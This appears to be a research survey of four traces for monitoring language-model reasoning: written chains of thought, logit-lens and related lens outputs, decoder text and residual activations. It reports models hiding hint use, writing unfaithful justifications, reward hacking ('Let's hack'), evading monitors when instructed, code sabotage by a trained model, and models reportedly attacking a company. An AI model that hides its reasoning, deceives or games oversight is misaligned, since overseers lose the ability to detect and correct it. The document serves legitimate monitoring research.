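# Four ways to read a language model's reasoning: native output, logit-lens text, decoder text and residual activations

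## The four traces and the models they are read from

Monitoring a language model means checking its behaviour for some property, such as whether it copied an answer that had leaked into the prompt or is working towards something the user did not ask for. The usual method is to read what the model writes. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and this text, the *explicit chain of thought*, partly shows how they reached the answer. *Latent reasoning* models carry the intermediate steps as vectors (long lists of numbers inside the network) and write only the answer, so their output does not show how they reached it.

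A monitor for such a model needs other material. The material a monitor reads is its *trace*, and researchers currently work with four kinds. Native output is the text the model itself generates. Logit-lens text and decoder text are both made by using a separate procedure to turn the model's hidden vectors into words. Residual activations are the hidden vectors themselves, untranslated. The possible contents of each trace depend on how a language model produces text.

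### From tokens to vectors and back

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as a token embedding, then a stack of residual blocks, then an unembedding. The embedding assigns a vector to each token. Each block, or *layer*, contains an attention component, which moves information between token positions, and a small feed-forward network, which works on each position separately.

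Neither component overwrites the vector it receives. It computes a result and adds it. After layer $\ell$, the vector at position $t$ is therefore a running sum:

$$h_t^{(\ell)} = e(x_t) + \sum_{i=1}^{\ell} r_t^{(i)}$$

Here $e(x_t)$ is the embedding of the token at that position and $r_t^{(i)}$ is what layer $i$ added there. Elhage and colleagues call this sum the *residual stream*, and its value after a given layer is a *residual activation*. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Anything a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so a late activation may still hold something an early layer computed.

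After the last layer, the model multiplies the final state $h_t$ by the *unembedding*, a matrix $W$ with one row per vocabulary token. This gives one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The program running the model then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or a random draw from the distribution (sampling). It appends that token to the text and runs the model again.

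At every step, the model produces a single token from a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries. Attention at later positions can still draw on the activations at earlier ones, including information that the token leaves out. In a chain of thought, earlier computation can therefore reach the answer through these activations as well as through the written words.

### Reasoning in words and reasoning in vectors

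A model with an explicit chain of thought uses the ordinary loop, writing a step and taking it as input so that the next step can build on it. Each token requires one pass through the network. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* that most of these tokens serve only fluency, while a few require planning but get no extra computation.

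Their method, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), keeps the loop and drops the words. It goes as follows:

1. The model processes the question and then a special begin-of-thought marker.
2. The last-layer state at the marker's position becomes the first latent state, $z_1$. The program skips the choice of a token and feeds $z_1$ straight back in, in the place where the next token's embedding would normally go.
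3. The model runs again and produces $z_2$, which becomes the next input, and so on for $K$ steps.
4. The program inserts an end-of-thought marker, and ordinary decoding resumes with the answer.

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, write the loop compactly:

$$z_k = H_\theta(U^{(k-1)}), \qquad U^{(k)} = U^{(k-1)} \oplus z_k$$

$U^{(k-1)}$ is the sequence of input vectors so far, $H_\theta$ returns the last-layer state at its final position, and $\oplus$ means "append".

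$K$ is usually six and usually fixed in advance. Hao and colleagues also tried a small classifier that decides when to stop. They found that it worked about as well, but kept the fixed length for simplicity. Some studies list seven states for a six-step model because the model produces one state at the begin-of-thought marker and one at each of the six latent positions. The program feeds back only the first six.

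During the latent phase, the model has no official next-token distribution because nobody intends the states to become words. Hao and colleagues note that one can still multiply a latent state by $W$ and look at the resulting probabilities, and the logit lens relies on this.

SoftThinking, a latent method that *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) summarises, feeds back a probability-weighted mixture of vocabulary embeddings instead of the raw state, so its latent inputs keep a direct tie to tokens. Coconut and its successor CODI have no such built-in tie, so any resemblance between their latent states and words has to come from training.

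### Training a model to reason without words

Coconut trains the model with a curriculum that starts with ordinary worked examples. At stage $k$, the trainers replace the first $k$ written steps with $k \times c$ latent states, where $c$ is a fixed number of states per step. For a problem with two written steps and $c = 1$, the model first sees question, step 1, step 2, answer. In the next stage it sees question, $z_1$, step 2, answer. In the last stage it sees question, $z_1$, $z_2$, answer.

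The training loss covers only the text that remains after the latent states. Hao and colleagues stress that $z_1$ is therefore trained to help the model predict what comes next, not to be a compressed copy of step 1. A monitor that expects to find step 1 in $z_1$ relies on a property that the training does not enforce.

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replaced the curriculum with self-distillation, in which one model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher run sees the question and learns to write the chain and the answer. The student run sees the question, generates six latent states and learns to write the answer. A third term ties the runs together, so that the total loss is

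$$L = \alpha T + \beta S + \gamma D$$

$T$ and $S$ are the losses on the text that the teacher run and the student run learn to write, and the Greek letters are fixed weights. $D$ is the average absolute difference, over all layers, between the teacher's and the student's activations at the colon token in "The answer is:". The teacher's activations at that token reflect the whole written chain, so $D$ trains the student to produce similar activations without the chain. $D$ accounts for most of CODI's improvement over training on answers alone. With GPT-2 as the base model, CODI solved 43.7% of problems in GSM8k, a standard set of grade-school word problems, compared with 24.5% without $D$ and 19.1% for a model trained on answers alone.

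Two details of CODI matter for reading its latent states. A two-layer network, followed by normalisation, transforms each state before it goes back in, so the vector that leaves the last layer differs from the one that enters the next step. Shen and colleagues also removed the final step from the teacher's chain because the model could otherwise copy that step's result to the answer, and accuracy fell to 31.7% when they left it in. CODI therefore learns to imitate reasoning that stops one step short of the answer.

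Neither method's training signal specifies which latent state should hold which step. Wei and colleagues built SIM-CoT to provide this signal by adding a second language model, the *auxiliary decoder*, which learns to write out step $k$ from the latent state $z_k$.

These are small models. GPT-2 in its small version has about 0.1 billion parameters, and the other common base, Llama-3.2-1B, has about one billion. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduces both Coconut and CODI on a model of 4 billion, and Wei and colleagues went up to 8 billion, but most of the interpretability evidence comes from the lower end. Nor does the method obviously improve with size. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, moved from GPT-2 to Llama-3.2-1B, explicit reasoning on GSM8k-style sums rose from 41.6% to 59.4%, CODI rose from 42.2% to 56.0%,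 and Coconut barely moved, from 33.1% to 35.7%. (Their Llama figure for Coconut is well below the 45.3% in earlier published work.)

### Which model offers which trace

A monitor is a procedure that scores a trace for whether some behaviour is present. A prompted off-the-shelf language model and one trained on labelled examples may give the same text very different scores. If a monitor fails, the fault may therefore lie in the trace or in the procedure.

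*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compares three types of trace: native text, verbalised latent states, and activations. It uses two methods to verbalise latent states, the logit lens and SIM-CoT's decoder, so there are four traces in practice. Its four models all start from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the largest base model for which both CODI and SIM-CoT have public checkpoints.

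| Trace | No reasoning | Explicit reasoning | CODI | SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native output | answer | reasoning and answer | answer | answer |
| Logit-lens text | – | – | yes | yes |
| Decoder text | – | – | – | yes |
| Residual activations | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The logit-lens row has dashes for the first two models because Ferreira and colleagues use the lens to verbalise latent states, which those models lack, though one can apply an unembedding to the hidden states of any transformer. The dashes in the decoder row mark models for which nobody has trained a decoder, so decoder text cannot be produced for them. Besides the bare answer, activations are the only trace available from every model, provided the monitor has access to the model's internals, which a customer using a text interface does not.

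### One problem, four traces

Ferreira and colleagues illustrate the formats with a GSM8k problem in which Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. The task is to work out how much she makes a day. The prompt ends with a hint from the user that the answer is 18.

**Native output.** The model with explicit reasoning writes `16-3-4=9`, then `9*2=18`, then the answer, 18. The other three write only that the answer is 18.

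**Logit-lens text.** For CODI and SIM-CoT, the monitor gets seven lines, one per state, each with the ten highest-scoring tokens. Ferreira and colleagues print only the layout for this problem, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe show real lists for a similar one. In that problem, Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. In a Coconut model that answered correctly, the top tokens of the second, fifth and seventh lists are 30 (the crossword time), 40 (the sudoku time) and 70 (the total). The other four lists start with hash signs or an end-of-sequence marker. Lower entries are noisier, and the second list has 300 in tenth place.

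**Decoder text.** SIM-CoT's decoder turns the six latent states of the duck-egg problem into six equations: `16-7=9`, `16-9=7`, `16-9=7`, `9*2=18`, `16*2=32` and `24-8=16`. The first subtracts the three eaten eggs and the four baked ones together, and the fourth gives the income, so these two would be enough to solve the problem. The second and third rearrange the first, and the last contains 24 and 8, which don't appear in the question. Because all six are well-formed equations, a reader could easily take them for the model's actual reasoning.

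**Residual activations** are vectors of numbers, so they contain no text to quote. Ferreira and colleagues save them, before normalisation, after layers 1, 4, 8, 12, 15 and 16. Each vector in Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers, so the six layers yield 12,288 numbers per token. People can't interpret these numbers by looking at them, so researchers usually train a *probe*, a small classifier that learns which directions in the activations matter for predicting one stated property.

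Suppose the monitor's job is to tell whether the model relied on the hint. In this example the hint is also the right answer, so the answer 18 alone doesn't show whether the model did the sum or copied the user. Ferreira and colleagues get the true label by running the same question again without the hint. A case counts as *hint-reliance* if the model gives the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. The monitor is given only the hinted run and has to infer whether the answer would have changed without the hint.

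### Present, extractable, used

Claims about what a trace "reveals" tend to run three different things together.

The weakest claim is that the information is present, meaning that some function of the trace, however complicated, would separate cases with the property from cases without it. A stronger claim is that a given reader, such as a person, a prompted language model or a trained probe, can extract it. One reader's success is little evidence that another would succeed, and a person who finds only junk in a token list has not shown that the latent state lacks the information. The third claim is that the model uses the information. Reading the trace cannot establish this, so someone has to remove or change the information and see whether the answer changes.

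Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran an intervention of this kind. They inserted the end-of-thought marker after zero to five latent steps and compared the answer with the one the model gave after all six. On sums, every model needed at least some of its latent steps. On two logic datasets, PrOntoQA and ProsQA, the models almost always gave the same answer with no latent steps at all. This makes it harder to accept Hao and colleagues' conclusion that Coconut was carrying out something like a breadth-first search on ProsQA. They had projected its latent states onto the vocabulary and seen several candidate next steps at once. Those candidates may well be there, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe allow that a search could take place when the latent phase runs its full length, or while the model processes the prompt. But if the model gives the same answer without the latent states, the answer cannot depend on what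 those states contain. Dilgren and Wiegreffe advise checking that a task needs the latent steps before interpreting them.

The same distinction separates *monitorability* from *faithfulness*. A model is monitorable for a behaviour if a monitor can detect that behaviour from a trace. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Faithfulness therefore requires the model to use what the trace describes, while monitorability requires only that some reader can extract the information from the trace.

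A trace can be useful to a monitor even when it misrepresents the computation. In one example from Ferreira and colleagues, the model writes `20-4=16`, then `16/20*100=80`, and then answers 60, the number in the hint. The chain doesn't explain where the 60 came from, but the contradiction is strong evidence that the model used the hint. A list of tokens might also track the computation exactly and still be useless to a monitor that cannot piece the steps together. Monitorability also depends on what the monitor is looking for, since a trace that exposes reliance on a hint may contain nothing about deception.

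### Scoring a monitor

Most comparisons of monitors report the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A monitor that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.0.

As an example, the monitor might score five answers, giving 0.9 and 0.4 to the two that relied on a hint and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the three that did not. Pairing each answer from the first group with each from the second gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all three scores in the second group, while the 0.4 is higher than 0.3 and 0.1 but lower than 0.6. The answer that relied on a hint therefore has the higher score in five of the six pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half.

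AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five leaves it at 0.83. This makes AUROC convenient for comparing monitors whose scores run on different scales, but it doesn't show how well a monitor works at a given alarm threshold, which matters to its users. With a threshold of 0.5, this monitor catches one of the two hint-reliant answers and raises a false alarm on one of the three honest ones, but after the halving it catches neither hint-reliant answer.

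## Native output: the text the model writes

Native output is the easiest trace to collect, because the model produces it anyway and a monitor can read it without access to the model's internals. Its content depends on whether the model writes down its reasoning and on how much of that reasoning the developer shares.

### Answer, chain or summary

A latent reasoning model's native output is just an answer, like that of a model that doesn't reason at all. The answer alone can sometimes show what the model relied on. When a prompt contains a wrong hint and the model repeats it, the hint is almost certainly the reason. Ferreira and colleagues found that, without a hint, CODI and SIM-CoT gave a randomly chosen wrong answer on under 1% of GSM8k problems and under 10% of questions in ECQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense. They therefore used correct answers as hints, so that the answer alone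 wouldn't reveal whether the model had relied on the hint.

Models with an explicit chain of thought also write out their steps before the answer, often in thousands of tokens. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) measured how much a monitor misses if it reads only the answer text. Young gave 12 reasoning models with publicly downloadable weights multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, and collected 10,506 cases in which the model chose the hinted wrong answer. A program then searched the chain and the answer text separately for words linked to the hint, such as "professor" when the hint was a professor's opinion. Such words appeared only in the chain in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer text in 0.5%. The chain-only share ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash.

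These figures are rough. Young's keywords include "source" and "pattern", which also appear in ordinary reasoning, and a long chain is more likely to contain them than a short answer. Young also counted every hinted wrong answer as a case of influence, though a model may sometimes have made the same mistake without the hint. The gap is probably in the right direction, even if its size is wrong.

Some readers get only a summary of the chain. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested only models whose internal chains they could read, because they wanted to assess the reasoning itself rather than a summary. If a hint is missing from a summary, the reader can't tell whether the model left it out of the chain or the summary omitted it. Publishing the full chain would remove that doubt, but Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025),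 in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, warn that developers would then come under pressure to train the chain to look safe, which could make it less informative. They make no recommendation on whether to publish it.

### What sampling throws away

Each token in a chain or an answer is a single pick from a whole distribution. For a prompt $x$, a chain $c$ and an answer $y$, the model's probability of producing exactly this text is

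$$p_\theta(c, y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p_\theta(c_t \mid x, c_{<t}) \; \prod_{m} p_\theta(y_m \mid x, c, y_{<m})$$

The text shows which token was chosen at each step but not the probabilities the model assigned. Suppose the model gives "18" a probability of 0.55 and "20" a probability of 0.40. Greedy decoding writes "18", just as it would if "18" had a probability of 0.99, so a monitor that reads only the text can't distinguish the two cases.

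A hint can have a large effect on the model's answer probabilities without changing its greedy answer. Suppose a hint raises the probability of the hinted answer from 0.10 to 0.45, while another answer stays ahead at 0.50. Ferreira and colleagues compare greedy answers with and without the hint, so by their definition this is not hint-reliance. To detect the effect, someone would have to record the probabilities or sample many answers to the same prompt.

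A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information. In Llama-3.2-1B, the state that produces a token takes up about 33,000 bits, at 16 bits per entry. Much of that capacity may hold nothing of interest to a monitor, but the monitor can't tell from the token alone.

### Turning text into a score

The simplest text monitor is an off-the-shelf language model with a prompt. Ferreira and colleagues use Qwen3-14B, a model of 14 billion parameters. It receives the problem, the hint and the response, with the instruction to output "Yes" if the hint steered the answer and "No" otherwise. A plain yes or no would sort all cases into two piles with no order inside them, so the score uses the probabilities of the two words:

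$$s = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

Each term includes variants such as "YES". If the monitor assigns a total probability of 0.36 to the forms of "yes" and 0.54 to the forms of "no", with the remaining 0.10 on other tokens, the score is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.54) = 0.4.

A prompted monitor needs no training data and can be adapted to a different behaviour by rewriting the prompt. But it depends on evidence that a reader would recognise, so Ferreira and colleagues applied theirs only to the model with explicit reasoning.

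A fine-tuned monitor is also a language model, but it no longer produces words. Ferreira and colleagues replace its unembedding with a classification head, a linear layer that reduces the monitor's final hidden state $h$ to one number:

$$s = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ on labelled cases, with a loss of $-\log s$ for cases of hint-reliance and $-\log(1-s)$ for all others. It also adapts the rest of the network through LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

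A fine-tuned monitor can learn cues that nobody thought to put in a prompt, and it can use text that people find unreadable. On bare answers, it can even do better than the rule "the answer matches the hint", presumably because it is also given the question and can learn which questions the model tends to get wrong unaided. A good score from a fine-tuned monitor therefore doesn't prove that the model's text reveals the behaviour.

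The main difficulty is getting the labels. For hint-reliance, a second run without the hint provides them, but for a behaviour such as deception, there may be no run that would show whether the model was deceptive. A fine-tuned monitor also detects only the behaviour in its labels, and it may learn patterns in the training questions that don't hold elsewhere. Several of the monitors that Ferreira and colleagues trained on ECQA did clearly worse on a different set of questions.

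### Why a chain can inform without being faithful

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a written chain might expose misbehaviour. One is necessity. In a transformer, information moves only upwards through the layers. A result from layer 12 can reach layer 13 at a later position but can never reach layer 3, unless the model writes a token and reads it back in at the bottom. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can hold must therefore pass through the text at some point. (Coconut and CODI feed vectors back in at the bottom instead, so the argument doesn't cover them, and Korbak and colleagues list latent reasoning among the threats to monitoring.)

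If a model needs its chain of thought to complete a task, the chain must contain some of the information the model used, but it may omit other relevant reasoning. In principle, a model could also use words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues expect chains to be readable by default because models learn from human text before they are trained to reason.

The other reason is propensity, meaning that models often write out reasoning they could have done without writing it down. Developers usually reward a reasoning model for its final answer and put no direct pressure on the chain of thought, so the chain may contain things that training has discouraged in the answer. Some models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their tests. But models may not always write out this reasoning, and a penalty on long chains might be enough to make them do it less.

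Copying a hint takes very little computation, so a monitor can't count on the model needing to write the hint down. The model can leave it out and write a plausible argument for the hinted answer. The chain of thought may still help a monitor, for instance if its steps lead to a different answer from the one the model gives.

Critics of chain-of-thought monitoring regard the chain as weak evidence about the model's computation. In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) showed that written reasoning can justify an answer that hidden computation has already determined. The models had been trained to do this, so the result doesn't show how often it happens in models without such training.

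### How often models mention what moved them

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic set the pattern for measuring omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU (general academic knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The hints included an authority's opinion, a previous answer, a visual pattern and illicitly obtained information. When a hint influenced the answer, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. Where reinforcement learning had increased the use of hints, the models mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

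Both models are now old. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters and found that the rate of acknowledging the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. Low acknowledgement is therefore not inherent to written reasoning, though even the best model failed to mention the hint in about one case in ten. All but the smallest of the 12 models are far larger than the most closely studied latent reasoning models.

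The rates also depend on the counting method. Young reports that three automatic classifiers, applied to the same 10,276 cases, produced overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints attributed to a professor, for example, a language model acting as judge found an acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases, while Young's keyword search found a relevant word in nearly 98%. A model can write "the professor suggests B" without acknowledging that this is why it chose B, so the keyword search may be counting mentions that fall well short of an acknowledgement.

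### Measuring monitorability itself

Emmons and colleagues score two properties of the chain, each from 0 to 4. *Legibility* is whether the user could read and follow the chain. *Coverage* is whether it contains all the steps the user would need to reach the same answer. A complete derivation in German in reply to an English question gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. A chain that says only "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" in reply to a question about the sides of a triangle gets 4 for legibility and 2 for coverage. They don't measure faithfulness because, they argue, nobody can yet observe a model's true reasoning well enough to compare the chain with it.

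Emmons and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the grader. They tested it by encoding the text of good chains or deleting steps, and confirmed that the relevant score fell. They then had it grade the chains of five reasoning models on difficult problems, using only the problems each model had solved. Average legibility was between 97% and 100% of the maximum, and average coverage was between 95% and 99%.

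These scores are compatible with the low acknowledgement rates. Emmons and colleagues chose hard problems because the model should need written steps to solve them, whereas it needs hardly any to follow a hint. Coverage would also be high if the model settled on an answer and then made up a tidy argument for it, since the grader checks whether the steps support the answer, not whether they produced it. The scores are best used as an early warning, because a drop would mean that chains had become harder to read or less complete. A high score doesn't rule out that a model is hiding something.

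*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2026) tests a monitor directly. In its test suite, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. Intervention tests change something in the task, such as by adding a hint, and the monitor judges whether the change influenced the first model's answer. Process tests use problems with few possible solution routes, and the monitor identifies which steps the model took. In outcome-property tests, the monitor judges a measurable feature of the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. These come closest to testing for misbehaviour itself, while the other two types mainly reward a model for explaining itself fully.

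The suite's score, g-mean² (the squared geometric mean), multiplies the share of positive cases that the monitor catches by the share of negative cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, and one that flags every case scores 0. Unlike AUROC, g-mean² measures the monitor's actual decisions. Guan and colleagues found that scores generally rise as chains get longer, and that monitors that see the chain do much better than monitors that see only actions and final outputs.

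### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had earlier described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Astra sometimes succeeded in avoiding detection when OpenAI instructed it to. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning concealed inside unrelated text, and concludes that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

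The decline also appears without any instruction to hide. On a test suite based on Guan and colleagues' work, monitors given only the chain did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most chain lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter chains, some of which are empty or nearly empty, and the gap narrows as chains get longer. It persists in two of the test environments, where a change to the task shifted the distribution of Astra's answers but the reasons in the chain looked independent of the change. Monitors given only actions did better on Astra, although OpenAI attributes part of that gain to flaws in the tests. The monitor in the aggregate results was GPT-5.6 Sol, which may read chains like its own more easily.

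Astra's design has added to the concern. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future ...*, reports that part of the model uses "recurrent depth", in which a block of layers runs repeatedly on its own output without writing any text in between. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Several critics worry less about Astra than about the precedent, since other developers might take the method further. The test results can't settle this argument, because either more computation per token or a general gain in ability would reduce a model's need to write steps down.

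Both camps can accept that an incriminating chain is valuable evidence. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading chains was one of the only ways to piece together how several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026. A harmless-looking chain is much weaker evidence, as Korbak and colleagues concede for any task that a model can do without writing. It is unclear how many dangerous tasks still require written steps, but OpenAI believes that Astra needs them less than its predecessor did. The company has said that it will not let monitoring weaken further beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It names activation monitoring as one possible alternative to reading the chain.

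## How the logit lens turns a hidden state into words

Activation monitoring starts from vectors, and the *logit lens* turns a vector into a short list of words, using only parts the model already has. It puts a hidden state through the unembedding, as the model does with its final state, and lists the tokens that come out on top. ("Logit" is the usual name for a token's score before softmax.)

### The procedure

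For a hidden state $h$, the steps are:

1. Normalise $h$, using the same rescaling that the model applies to its final state.
2. Multiply the result by the unembedding $W$, which gives one score per vocabulary token.
3. Apply softmax to turn the scores into probabilities.
4. List the $k$ most probable tokens, often ten.

The first three steps fit on one line:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W\,\mathrm{norm}(h))$$

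In an invented example, a model has vectors with three entries and a vocabulary of four tokens. The normalised state is (2, 1, −1). The logit lens scores a token by multiplying its row of $W$ by the state entry by entry and adding up the products. The row for "30" is (1.5, 0.5, 0), so its score is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 + (−1) × 0 = 3.5.

| Token | Row of $W$ | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "30" | (1.5, 0.5, 0) | 3.5 | 0.70 |
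| "3" | (1, 0, −0.5) | 2.5 | 0.26 |
| "plus" | (0, 1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| "the" | (−0.5, 0.5, 1) | −1.5 | 0.005 |

With $k = 2$, the list is "30" and "3", which together hold 96% of the probability. Softmax doesn't change the order, so the scores alone would give the same list, but the probabilities also show how much the list leaves out.

The logit lens produces a list of the ten top-ranked words for any vector of the right length, even one filled with random numbers, so getting a list is no evidence that the hidden state had anything to do with words.

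### Reading the middle layers

The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist, which applied it to GPT-2. The largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers, and the lens gives a list of candidate next words for each one. Very early layers sometimes produced nonsense. Later layers produced words of roughly the right kind, then better guesses, which were often close to the final prediction well before the last layer. For instance, when the text broke off after "model with 175", an intermediate guess was "million", but the final prediction was a comma.

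The logit lens isn't guaranteed to work. One could build a model that gives exactly the same outputs as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors at every layer, and the lens would show nonsense until the last layer. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds its result to a shared vector, so leaving most of the vector unchanged is easy. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

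The shared vector also makes it clear what the lens ignores. The final state is the state after layer $\ell$ plus everything that the later layers add:

$$h^{(L)} = h^{(\ell)} + \sum_{i=\ell+1}^{L} r^{(i)}$$

The lens treats the sum on the right as zero, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. This does little harm if the later layers only refine a guess, but more if they move information from one part of the vector to another.

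To see why, suppose an earlier layer in the example above holds the same content with the first and third entries swapped, as (−1, 1, 2). The scores are now 3 for "the", 2 for "plus", −1 for "30" and −2 for "3", so "the" ranks first even though the state has lost no information. Belrose and colleagues call this kind of mismatch *representational drift* and found that the typical pattern of variation in hidden states differs more between layers that are further apart.

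The logit lens works poorly on some models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and the 125-million-parameter version of OPT, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the one the model had just read. The lens is also biased toward certain tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging the lens's probabilities over a large amount of text and comparing them with the model's own averages. The gap was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with 0.0068 bits between two separate models of very different sizes, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B.

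### The tuned lens

If the trouble is that each layer uses its own arrangement, one can learn a translation for each. The *tuned lens* of Belrose and colleagues inserts a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ before the usual steps:

$$\text{tuned}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h + b_\ell))$$

In the invented example, $A_\ell$ would swap the two entries back. The constant $b_\ell$ accounts for what the later layers add on average, which the plain lens leaves out. Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, bringing the lens's distribution as close as possible to the model's final distribution for the same position. Because the target is the model's own prediction, training doesn't reward the lens for finding correct answers that the model would have missed.

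In models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens and had much less bias. Belrose and colleagues also used the sequence of predictions across layers to detect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, often with near-perfect accuracy.

But matching the final prediction is an odd training goal for a lens meant to show intermediate steps. If a model computes 21 and then 42 on its way to 49, a lens that shows 49 at every layer gets the lowest training loss.

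### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in Anthropic's Claude models. On one prompt, the model had to identify Mars as a step towards the answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. The logit lens found both "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% it found only fragments such as "vah".

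Their alternative, the *Jacobian lens*, also puts a matrix in front of the unembedding, but they calculate the matrix from the model instead of training it to match an output. A small change to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ shifts the final-layer state at that position and at every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix of those sensitivities. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over a thousand prompts:

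$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h^{(L)}_{t'}}{\partial h^{(\ell)}_{t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad \text{jacobian}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h))$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the same as the logit lens. Otherwise, a token scores highly when a state like this one would, on average, make the model more likely to produce that token now or later. On the Mars prompt, the list began with "color", moved to "Mars" and ended with "red".

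Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens on six sets of prompts where they knew which unspoken word the model should need. The Jacobian lens recovered the most words on every set, and the tuned lens came last. All three agree in the final few layers. The logit lens did well enough that Gurnee and colleagues still call it very useful in practice.

They also tested whether the model uses what the lens shows. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the part of the activation associated with "spider" with the part associated with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, a swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the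 time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

The word-like part of the activations contained about 25 active token directions at a time, accounted for less than 10% of the variance, and carried meaningful content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. Removing the strongest of these directions nevertheless brought multi-step reasoning performance close to zero at the heaviest setting, though the model could still classify sentiment and extract facts from a passage. On GSM8K, the removal hurt performance far more when the model had to answer directly than when it could write out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that the written steps hold results the model would otherwise have to keep in its activations.

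The list is encouraging for a monitor when it contains something the output doesn't. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes a model the company had trained to sabotage code. On ordinary coding requests, "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared in the list at the start of the model's responses, even when the responses themselves looked unremarkable.

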